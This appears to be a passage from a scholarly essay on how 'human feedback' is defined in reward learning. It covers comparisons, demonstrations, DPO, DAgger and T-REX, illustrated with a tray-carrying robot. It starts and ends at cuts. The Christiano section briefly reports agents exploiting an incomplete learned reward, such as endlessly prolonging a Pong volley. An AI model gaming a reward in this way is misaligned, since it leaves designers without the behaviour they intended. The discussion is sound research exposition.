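| Says "keep off the rug" | Three sentences | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A robot that stood in the kitchen forever would obey the instruction, so the instruction needs interpreting. In the model, the interpretation depends on what the owner did not say. Suppose we add a third possibility, that the owner wants the robot to stay put, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Such an owner would say "keep off the rug" with probability 0.35, because they would more often say "stay". An owner who wants the robot to go around says it with probability 0.55, so the instruction is evidence for going around. Jeon and colleagues make the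 same point about "Do not go into the water". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference to the way people take "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all of them are.

The three signals all change the same belief, so the robot can combine them. If the owner's errors in each are independent, the robot multiplies the odds. The demonstration and the comparison together bring belief in "avoid" to 0.90, and adding the instruction raises it to 0.97.

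The engineers' reward function also fits the model. They wrote it without knowing about the rug, and in a house with no rugs "harmless" and "avoid" lead to the same behaviour. The function is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief stays at 0.50. The robot can still act well if it knows it is uncertain. The worst-case rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so a cautious robot chooses B and goes around the rug before the owner has given it any signal.

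That caution depends on how the rewards are scaled. Adding ten points to every reward under "avoid" leaves the owner's wishes unchanged, but it makes "harmless" the worst case for every trajectory, so the cautious robot crosses the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several fixed reference points for the rewards. The one that worked best in their tests gave the average behaviour from training a reward of zero.

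### What the evidence depends on

Suppose a stepladder was blocking A when the owner carried the tray along B, so the owner could only choose between B and C. Under both possibilities B is better than C by one point, so the owner takes B with probability 0.73. The demonstration therefore gives no information about the rug, and the robot's belief should stay at 0.50. A robot that hasn't noticed the ladder assumes that A was open and still raises its belief to 0.73, or to 0.95 if it also trusts the owner more (β = 3).

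Jeon and colleagues warn that engineers may get the choice set wrong when the person never sees it. Instructions have the same weakness. If the engineers add "go around the rug", meaning B, to the list of sentences, the robot's belief after "keep off the rug" falls from 0.77 to 0.69, because an owner who wanted B could now have asked for it directly. A comparison avoids much of this problem because the robot knows which two clips it showed, but it still needs the right β.

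A deeper difficulty is that behaviour doesn't reveal what people want unless we already know something about how they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", the rule that turns the reward function into actions. An owner who goes around the rug may want to avoid it and plan well, may want to cross it and always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and walk that way regardless. Every reward function fits the owner's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so even watching the owner forever wouldn't show which one is theirs.

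Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. The pairs with an absurd planner are among the simplest, and any sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the opposite reward function. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observation. The main assumption in Jeon and colleagues' formula is that β is positive, which means people choose better options more often. If β were −1, the owner's walk along B would lower belief in "avoid" to 0.27 instead of raising it to 0.73.

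Under the broad definition, something is evidence of what the designer wants only given a model of how people choose. A rater's choice between two clips needs the same assumption, so this isn't an objection to the broad definition in particular.

Even with the right model, different signals reveal different parts of what someone wants. Suppose the owner only mildly prefers the way around, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. An owner who never makes mistakes would demonstrate B, as under "avoid", so no number of demonstrations could separate the two cases, but a single comparison of A with C would. The difference matters if something blocks the way around, because the robot should then cross the rug if the preference is mild and stay in the kitchen under "avoid".

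Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general account of such gaps in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each source of data as a function of the true reward function and group together the reward functions that would yield identical data. No amount of data from that source can distinguish between functions in the same group. This may be harmless, since an engineer who only needs the best route doesn't need to know how the owner ranks the others. So the signals are all evidence about one reward function, but one kind of signal cannot always replace another.

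It is less clear that they are evidence about one person's wishes. The footnote refers to the designer's intent, but a paid rater's choices show most directly what the rater prefers. Shah and colleagues accept this for their contest and tell entrants to aim at how the raters will judge, not at what the organisers care about. Jeon and colleagues write that the relationship between designers' objectives and users' objectives "is not clear". They suggest that letting users reshape a home robot's goals may be desirable, while the designers of a self-driving car may need to fix some limits in advance. The tray example hides this problem because the owner is both designer and user.

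### Whether the common category is "feedback"

Under the model, these signals belong in one category because they are all evidence of what the designer wants, and a learner can combine them. That is a good reason to study them together, but it does not yet justify calling them feedback.

The model still separates narrow feedback from other signals, although Jeon and colleagues don't comment on this. In the choice sets and groundings they write out for each signal, the robot's own trajectory appears in the entries for corrections, for switching the robot off, and for reward and punishment, but not in those for demonstrations, instructions or handwritten reward functions. Comparisons may or may not refer to it, depending on whose trajectories the person compares. The signals that refer to the robot's trajectory are feedback in the narrow sense. The distinction doesn't affect the calculation,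 so "keep off the rug" gives 0.77 whether the owner says it before the first run or after the robot has crossed the rug.

Jeon and colleagues say they had to modify the original methods slightly to make a few signals fit, including reward and punishment. They treat praise as the person choosing what the robot did, and punishment as the person choosing what they had expected it to do. This is consistent with how the online trainers judged the virtual dog against its earlier performance.

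Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, group similar signals under the name "teaching signals". They divide these into demonstrations and advice, which a teacher can give without doing the task. Some advice is general and comes before learning starts. The rest depends on the situation and is either guidance, which "informs about future actions", or feedback, which "informs about past ones". "Keep off the rug", said before the first run, would be general advice, and the same words after a crossing would be corrective feedback. Najar and Chetouani say the literature uses these terms inconsistently, which makes the signals hard to compare.

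*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) uses "human guidance" as the general term and lists evaluative feedback as one of five forms. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, an earlier survey of the same five forms, uses "feedback" more loosely. It says all five "can be seen as feedback", but treats step-by-step demonstrations separately. OpenAI's account of the boat lists demonstrations and human feedback as separate remedies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the written reward function an "observation". The BASALT argument would work equally well with any of these terms.

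Shah and colleagues could defend their use of "feedback" by pointing to the training process as a whole. Their proposal describes a learning signal that can change as people's understanding of the task changes or as the system improves. Designers who watch an agent fail and then record more demonstrations are responding to what it did, much like the teacher in Hattie and Timperley's continuum, where correction gradually becomes instruction. This defense works for projects that repeat this cycle, but it doesn't cover demonstrations that people recorded once, before any agent existed.

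The contest itself shows how far the word can drift from its usual meaning. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, repeat the argument and say that imitation learning is a special case of learning from human feedback. They then describe the three winning teams:

- KAIROS, in first place, combined a navigation policy that imitated the demonstrations with an image classifier trained on about 82,000 pictures that people had labelled, and with subtasks that its members programmed by hand.
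- Obsidian, in second place, relied on imitating the demonstrations and used no other human input.
- NotYourRL, in third place, built a reward model, but a program generated its comparisons by rule, for example by always preferring a human's clip to an agent's. The reward model predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out and submitted an agent trained by imitation.

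By this account, none of the winning agents learned from a person's judgement of something an agent had done, though in the broad sense they all learned from human feedback. Someone who saw only the contest's title would probably assume they had learned from such judgements. The organisers explained their usage in a footnote, and a stated definition can't be false, but readers may see the phrase without the footnote.

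### Whether "any information" excludes anything

Critics can also object that the broad definition has no limit, since nearly anything could be evidence of what the designer wants. If the rug had a price tag of several thousand pounds, the tag would be evidence that the robot should keep off, yet nobody would call it human feedback. Three harder cases come from the way developers build AI systems.

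Pretraining text is the largest source of such evidence. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which is full of remarks about what people like, forbid and find rude, so it describes in detail the politeness a designer might want from an assistant. Under a blog post that introduced the contest's benchmark, *BASALT*, a reader asked whether entrants would have to disclose how much "task-specific feedback or data" they had used. The reply was that this was "pretty niche", since most entries would use only task-specific feedback. The next contest, in 2022, turned to models that also learn from general data. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues' retrospective on it, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describes the aim as fine-tuning foundation models (large models already trained on general data) from human feedback. That phrase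 treats the general data as something other than feedback, although the footnote's definition doesn't.

Source code can also be evidence of what a designer wants. To finish the cave-finding task, an agent had to throw a snowball. KAIROS's programmers wrote a rule that made the agent throw it as soon as the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave. The rule shows what the designers wanted at least as clearly as a demonstration does.

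The task environment can also give evidence of what the designer wants. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents trained on curiosity alone, with no reward signal, still tend to score well. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, a method that effectively gave the same reward for every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright tends to raise the score. Shah and colleagues treat such hints as a bias and chose Minecraft partly to avoid them. They also barred entrants from extracting extra information from the simulator, such as whether the agent is in a village. They set these limits through the choice of game and the rules rather than the definition.

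The definition does exclude some things, so the objection goes too far if it means that nothing is excluded. The weight of the tray and the position of the front door are facts a robot needs, but they are not facts about what anyone wants, so they fall outside the footnote's definition. Even some feedback in the narrow sense falls outside it. If the robot pushes a door that opens inwards and the owner says "you have to pull it", the remark is feedback in the narrow sense, but the owner's wishes were never in doubt. One could reply that the remark shows that the owner wants the door pulled, but the robot could have learned that from the hinges. The broad sense therefore doesn't quite contain the narrow one, although the footnote's "not just" suggests that it does.

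One way to draw a firmer limit is to require a human source. Kaufmann and colleagues do something like this when they restrict their survey to methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". That rules out hints from the environment and human help that only speeds up learning towards a goal somebody has already set. But people wrote the pretraining text and the source code, so requiring a human source doesn't by itself exclude either.

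Another option is to require that a learner use the signal. The word "learning" in the contest's title already implies this. The requirement excludes the snowball rule, which the agent runs but doesn't learn from. It doesn't exclude pretraining text, and it shares the drawback of Ramaprasad's definition, since a signal the system ignores wouldn't count as feedback.

The strictest option is to require a stated model that links the signal to what the designer wants. Jeon and colleagues require a choice set and a grounding. Metz and colleagues have a similar requirement: any information about the state of the world can count as a "measurement", but it becomes usable feedback only after a translation step assigns it a target and a value. For a spoken remark, that step might be a program that classifies it as negative, neutral or positive.

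| | Does it come from people? | Does the system learn from it? | Is there a stated model linking it to intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two clips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes, in methods that infer a reward function |
| Pretraining text | Yes | Yes | Not in ordinary next-word training |
| Source code | Yes | No | Only for reward functions, in inverse reward design |
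| Task environment | Only through its makers | Yes | Only if somebody supplies one |

Requiring a stated model handles these cases best, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives it a principled basis, because nobody can infer anything definite about a person's wishes from a signal without assuming how wishes produce signals. But whether something counts as feedback then depends on what the engineers do with it, so an untouched carpet is feedback for a robot that has a model of why people left it alone, but not for other robots. The push that the robot's software took for an accidental bump would not count, although the owner would say they had given feedback. A new kind of signal would not count until somebody worked out a model for it, and Jeon and colleagues expect that their own model won't fit every kind.

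## Comparisons and ratings

A choice between two clips counts as human feedback under every definition so far. But a comparison is only a format in which a person picks one of two outputs, and those outputs don't have to come from the system being trained.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human body. While an agent practised, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The person could pick one, call them equal, or say the clips could not be compared, which excluded the pair from the training data. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent learned from the reward model.

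Most raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence task description and knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula but assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 judgements each came close to agents trained on the real reward function. Human judgements ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those of a program that knew the real reward, except on one task where they were clearly better, apparently because the researchers had told the raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 judgements each, were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short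 clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, with 900 of their own judgements in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues then tested giving judgements only at the start of training, with a program in place of the human raters. The agents did badly because the reward model had learned from early behaviour and captured only part of the real goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. The researchers concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

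### How "preferences" became "human feedback"

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) also uses the phrase "human feedback" in its text, in a sense very close to the narrow one. After discussing demonstrations, Christiano and colleagues describe the alternative of letting a person give "feedback on our system's current behavior". They add that this feedback can define the task, so the same judgement also conveys to the system what people want. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, put "human feedback" in its title and stressed that a person can "spot and correct" unwanted behaviour.

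At the time, "human feedback" covered more than comparisons. Earlier in 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues used the term in the title of a paper on praise and punishment. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a person who communicates an intention through two "feedback channels", demonstrations and preferences. The demonstrations were collected before training began, so this is feedback in the broad sense, three years before the BASALT footnote.

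The name RLHF came later still. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper called its method preference-based reinforcement learning, although researchers now often cite it as a founding work of RLHF. Two groups had introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011. The new name at first meant learning from the same kind of judgement, which is probably why "human feedback" came to suggest comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes the reward model in RLHF as a function learned from "human preference rankings".

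Surveys have tried to widen the term again. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten kinds of signal under RLHF. Only four of these, all comparisons or rankings, belong to preference-based reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison "a very limited way to provide feedback". They are arguing against common practice, so "human feedback" in a paper on language models probably still means comparisons unless the paper defines it otherwise.

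### A choice between two bad answers

Suppose the owner of the tray robot watches two clips of it crossing the rug, one in which it spills the drinks and one in which it doesn't, and picks the one without the spill. This choice depends on the robot's behaviour, since the owner would have chosen differently if the spill had been in the other clip. But the choice doesn't show that the robot shouldn't be on the rug at all. A comparison can show that only if the robot goes around the rug in one of the clips, so the robot must already have tried it.

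Language models have the same problem. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. The model can still learn from the choice, even though every answer may be wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it gives a rater the same chance of picking an answer worth −5 over one worth −6 as of picking one worth 6 over one worth 5. Rating two clips as equal doesn't show whether they are good either, since a rater could do that for two perfect backflips or two falls.

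A comparison therefore evaluates without correcting. It also evaluates less than a mark does, because marks can show that both clips were bad. Ramaprasad's definition requires a reference level, but a comparison gives only the gap between two actual performances, so a strict reader could conclude that it isn't feedback. In ordinary usage, though, a writer who hears only that the second draft is better has received a little feedback. The BASALT footnote's "corrective information" should therefore mean information that someone can use to correct a policy, even if it doesn't contain the correction.

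A comparison often leaves out some of what the rater knows. Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic where raters used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one answer, and could add notes. The developers reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training the reward model.

### Judging text from another model

Reinforcement learning researchers call data on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, and off-policy if something else did. Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean answers from the current family of models. Even the 2017 experiment was on-policy only in a loose sense, because its reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far, including those of clips from the untrained agent.

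Off-policy comparisons are common because developers can reuse them. One popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only a stored set of pairs. Each pair has a prompt *x*, the answer *y*₊ that somebody chose and the answer *y*₋ that they rejected. DPO has no separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability since training began as the answer's reward:

*r*(*y*) = β · log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

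Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training. In this formula β controls how far the model may move from that copy, not how reliable the rater is. Training minimises:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would choose *y*₊. Before training, both rewards are zero, so this probability is 0.50. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the model's probability of giving the chosen answer and halves its probability of giving the rejected one, the σ term rises to 0.53.

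The model doesn't have to write anything during this process, because the program only calculates how likely the model would be to write each stored answer. If other models wrote the answers, the judgements didn't depend on how this model behaved, so they fail the narrow test, like the owner's complaint about the neighbour's robot.

Developers can also have a model write several answers, collect judgements on them, and then run DPO on the pairs. Those judgements are feedback on the model's own answers, even though the dataset is fixed before training starts, so "offline" does not mean the same thing as "off-policy". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* defines offline RLHF as learning from comparisons collected beforehand, possibly of answers from the same model at an earlier stage. Online RLHF can collect more comparisons during training.

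### Whether the model's own answers matter

There is a good theoretical reason to prefer judgements on a model's own answers. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a fixed comparison set may do little to correct mistakes that a model makes only when continuing its own text. The evidence is less uniform. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that training on fresh answers often works better, but it also gives reasons to study fixed sets.

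Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared running DPO on stored pairs from an existing dataset with running it on pairs that each model had just written. The same reward model judged both kinds of pairs. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length.

| Model | Win rate before training | After stored pairs | After pairs of its own answers |
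|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from judgements on its own answers as from stored pairs, while Zephyr gained less than half as much and Phi-2 got slightly worse. A second round of training helps to explain the difference. After Zephyr had trained on stored pairs, another round of them added 3.0 points, while a round on its own answers added 12.5. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from high-quality answers of its own. This is loosely similar to Hattie and Timperley's view that instruction should come before feedback.

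In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found a clearer advantage for a model's own answers. They had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a reward model scored them. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer its best answer to one that scored about two standard deviations below its average. The trained models beat their starting versions in 28 of 30 comparisons across languages and judges. Using answers from other sources reduced the benefit, but generating new pairs during training did not improve on the fixed set.

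That last result seems to conflict with the Pong failure of 2017, but the difference is probably due to how much the systems changed. The Pong agent began by acting at random and ended up in situations that no early clip had shown, while Zhang and colleagues made small changes to models that already worked, so the stored answers probably still resembled what the models would write. If so, feedback on past behaviour remains useful as long as the system still behaves in roughly that way.

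A reward model trained on stored judgements becomes unreliable when the policy changes. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by updating the reward model during training on the policy's latest answers, without new human labels. The reward model's own scores were used to sort answers into better and worse than expected for each prompt. Its average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on one chatbot test rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. They call the sorted answers "on-policy feedback". This feedback is about the system's behaviour, but no person judged the answers.

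The other two studies have the same gap. In both, a reward model shaped by people's judgements judged the new answers, so the results show the value of judging a model's own answers but not of having people do it. Researchers outside the large companies may find it hard to get better evidence. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

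### Ratings as hidden comparisons

In a rating, a person judges one output at a time, with a number or a thumbs up or down. A chatbot user who presses thumbs down is responding to what the system just did, so the rating fits the narrow sense of feedback better than a stored comparison of two other models' answers does. Some training methods learn directly from these ratings. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

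Ratings can give two bad answers low marks, which a comparison can't do, but people don't use rating scales consistently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give them consistently. In the robot tasks, the reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

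In the virtual dog experiment, trainers judged the same step against the dog's earlier behaviour, which is one way a rating scale shifts. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers can't see a learner's policy, so they have to estimate it from what they have watched. A rating is then a comparison with the behaviour the person expected, and nobody records that expectation.

A program that treats ratings as fixed scores can rank behaviors wrongly when people rate them relative to what the robot usually does. Suppose the owner rates each run against the robot's usual one, as in the COACH example. In the first week the robot usually crosses the rug, so crossing gets 0 and the bookcase route gets 3. In the second week it usually goes by the window, and the bookcase route gets −4. If the robot takes the bookcase route once each week and never crosses the rug in the second, a program that averages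 the ratings gives the bookcase route −0.5 and the rug 0. It ranks the rug higher, although the owner would have picked the bookcase route if they had compared clips of the two in either week.

The dog experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers told the trainers how well their dog already behaved and showed them examples. A rater who scores single answers from many unfamiliar models has no such history, but may still judge each answer against the ones they have just read. Even the simulated raters in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* needed a reference point, and scored each clip from 1 to 10 by where its total reward fell within the range of a calibration set of other clips. Anyone who stores a person's ratings for later training therefore loses information unless they also store what that person had seen before rating.

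## Demonstrations

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration usually isn't a judgement of a performance. The path the owner walks before the robot's first run is feedback only in the broad sense, because there is no performance to judge yet.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

Programs learn from demonstrations in two main ways. Imitation learning copies the behaviour. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each recorded moment becomes a question with a known answer: in state *s*, the person took action *a*. Training adjusts the policy π to make the person's actions as probable as possible:

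maximise the average of log π(*a* | *s*) over the recorded pairs (*s*, *a*)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) traces behavioral cloning to 1988 and gives the example of ALVINN, an early self-driving system that learned to mimic human drivers. Because ALVINN learned from demonstrations, nobody had to write a reward function for good driving.

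Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the goal behind the behaviour, by searching for the reward function that best explains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward function.

Suppose the owner demonstrates the route by the window and later moves the rug there, leaving the straight route clear. A robot that cloned the demonstration may still go by the window and roll over the rug, while one that inferred that the owner wants the rug avoided will take the straight route. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this idea to a paper from 2000, which argued that the reward is the "most succinct and transferable description of a task".

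Only the inverse method treats a demonstration as evidence of intent. A cloned policy tends to act as the owner did, but it contains no estimate of what the owner wants. If the owner stumbles while carrying the tray, cloning teaches the stumble along with the route, whereas a method that allows for human error can treat the stumble as a mistake. Cloning therefore uses demonstrations as the truth about what to do rather than as possibly flawed evidence, and Shah and colleagues object to designers using reward functions in much the same way.

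Inferring a demonstrator's goal is harder than copying their behaviour, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites results showing that demonstrations in as few as two environments can remove the ambiguity, if the environments respond differently enough to the same actions.

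The extra work can improve results. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with language models on mathematical, medical and general questions. Training on a reward function inferred from experts' written reasoning worked better than directly imitating such reasoning in most of the settings tested.

### The case against counting demonstrations

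The main objection to counting demonstrations as human feedback comes from the narrow definition, because the person would normally have shown the same thing whatever the system did.

Kaufmann and colleagues give four other reasons for preferring interactive feedback, which they state as drawbacks of inverse reinforcement learning:

- A program generally can't identify the reward function reliably from demonstrations.
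- The method works only where somebody can supply good demonstrations. An owner with a broken arm can't carry the tray but can still say which clip is better.
- The trained system struggles to do better than the demonstrator.
- People often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. An owner in a hurry may step over the rug with the tray but still want the robot to go around.

They argue that interactive feedback can target whatever the program is unsure about, is much easier to give, and draws out preferences about the machine's own behaviour.

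Najar and Chetouani exclude demonstrations for a different reason. They treat feedback as a kind of advice, which a teacher gives "without executing the task". They note that some earlier papers called demonstrations advice.

### The case for counting them

Shah and colleagues' footnote directly implies that imitation learning counts as learning from human feedback. They also cite a system that learned to summarise articles, first by imitating human summaries and then from comparisons between summaries, and they credit the result of both stages to learning from human feedback. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a later BASALT dataset, also lists imitation learning among the ways of using human feedback.

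The formula from Jeon and colleagues, which gave similar answers for a demonstration and a comparison in the rug example, provides a more substantial argument. If people never made mistakes, the formula would reduce to a set of inequalities. Picking clip ξ₁ over clip ξ₂ would show that

*r*(ξ₁) ≥ *r*(ξ₂)

and demonstrating the path ξ_D would show that

*r*(ξ_D) ≥ *r*(ξ) for every path ξ that the person could have taken.

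With ten possible paths, one demonstration would be equivalent to nine comparisons. It can also reveal things that a particular comparison can't. If both clips end at the front door, choosing between them gives no evidence about whether the owner wants the tray to reach the door, but a demonstration that ends there gives some. On this view, a demonstration is a large set of comparisons, and it would be odd to call each comparison feedback but not the demonstration.

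### Arguments about the word and arguments about usefulness

Kaufmann and colleagues' four drawbacks concern how useful demonstrations are. If researchers overcame all of them, demonstrations would be an excellent way to train a robot, but a path its owner recorded before its first run would still not be about anything the robot had done.

Villin and colleagues have made progress on the first drawback. Their program chooses the conditions in which the expert demonstrates, much as other programs choose which clips to show a rater. It tries every available condition until its estimate of the reward function is good enough, then chooses the conditions where it predicts that demonstrations will be most informative. With up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods, it learned a reward function that transferred as well as theirs. The expert demonstrates at the program's request but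 isn't responding to anything the learner did, so interactive teaching isn't always feedback in the narrow sense.

The fourth drawback comes closest to being about what "feedback" means, because the owner in a hurry shows their own behaviour, while a rater judges the robot's. But the complaint is still that the owner's behaviour makes the data misleading. If people always did exactly what they wanted robots to do, the data would not be misleading in this way, but showing would still differ from judging.

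Najar and Chetouani's criterion is for "advice", not "feedback". It classifies signals by what the teacher has to do rather than by what the signal is about, so an instruction given before the first run counts as advice.

Jeon and colleagues' formula also concerns usefulness. It shows that a program can learn from both signals in the same way. The bundle argument doesn't change this, because the nine comparisons are between paths the owner could have taken, and the robot took none of them. Shah and colleagues' claim about imitation learning is correct given their definition, so it can't support that definition.

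The objection about independence is therefore the only argument on either side that bears on the ordinary meaning of "feedback". It excludes only demonstrations that are independent of what the system did, and some demonstrations are not.

### Demonstrating after a failure

When the robot crosses the rug and the owner says "no, like this" and walks around the rug with the tray, the demonstration counts as feedback, because the owner would not have given it if the robot had gone around. Najar and Chetouani call this a "corrective demonstration" and list it as a kind of feedback. Their classification fits poorly with their definition of advice, since the owner has to carry out the task to give the demonstration, but it matches ordinary usage.

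As with the push, only part of this signal depends on the robot's behaviour. The robot's mistake explains why the owner demonstrated at that moment, but not the path they showed, which might be identical to one they recorded a week earlier. If the engineers add the path to other demonstrations and train the program to imitate them all, the program never learns that the robot did something wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a project in which people stepped in when an agent failed. These people gave feedback in the narrow sense, but the researchers used it as demonstrations. They trained on the behaviour that people supplied and did not directly use the fact that somebody had stepped in.

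### DAgger: labelling the states that the learner reached

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out to fix a weakness of cloning. A cloned policy is trained only on situations the expert encountered, so one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's path, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average over *T* steps. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors at the same rate would average 0.1.

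Their algorithm, DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the program trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task itself, and the expert gives the correct action for every state it reaches.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

Under certain assumptions, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to *T*. Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each of about 1,000 images per lap. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were much alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

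Whether these labels are feedback in the narrow sense depends on whether one considers them together or one at a time. The labels as a whole depend on the learner's behaviour, because the expert would have seen different images if the learner had steered differently. But for any single image, the expert gives the same joystick position whatever the learner did there.

On balance, DAgger narrowly counts as feedback. When the kart is about to slide off the edge, its own earlier steering put it there, and the human expert's "steer left" is a response to that. Ross and colleagues call DAgger imitation learning, so a method can be both imitation learning and feedback. In the same paper's Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program, so the labels weren't human, though they depended on the learner's behaviour in the same way.

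### Editing a model's answer

A person who rewrites a chatbot's answer is responding to that answer, and the changes depend on what it contains, so the edit is feedback in the narrow sense. But the finished text looks just like something the person might have written from scratch.

Jeon and colleagues point out that a program can treat a person's improved version of its output as a demonstration, chosen from everything the person could have produced, or as a comparison, in which the person prefers the new version to the program's own. Suppose someone corrects one wrong date in a ten-sentence answer. Cloning the edited answer trains the program on all ten sentences, with nothing to indicate that one mattered more, whereas comparing the two versions isolates the date as the only difference.

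An edit can be read as feedback on a system's output only if the original output is available. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish corrections, which people make after the system has acted, from interventions, which they make while it is acting. After a correction, the uncorrected behaviour is on record, but after an intervention, a program can only estimate what the system would have done. Developers who save only the edited text also lose the record of the uncorrected behaviour, which turns the feedback into a demonstration.

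### Ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addresses the third of the four drawbacks, that systems struggle to outperform their demonstrators. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations produce a poor policy. The paper's method, T-REX, also needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as RLHF does, to fit a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations.

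Ranking demonstrations adds information that the demonstrations alone lack. A reward function that gives zero for everything makes any demonstration look optimal, but ranking one demonstration above another rules that function out. A ranking also shows which features go with better performance, and a program can then pursue those features further than any demonstrator did. The policies trained this way often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

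In the simulated robot tests, neither the demonstrations nor the rankings came from people. The researchers saved a partly trained agent at regular intervals, recorded a run from each version, and ranked the runs by the true score. The tests show that the inference works on poor but correctly ranked demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also report that T-REX tolerates considerable noise in the ranking, which matters more when people supply the ranking.

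A person's ranking of demonstrations is feedback on the demonstrators' performances, not the learner's. Published classifications differ on where such rankings belong. Sun and van der Schaar classify by the form of the data, and they group T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations, with RLHF because both learn from preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues classify by when people supply the data, and they put ranked demonstrations among the non-interactive signals that can initialise a reward model.

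### InstructGPT

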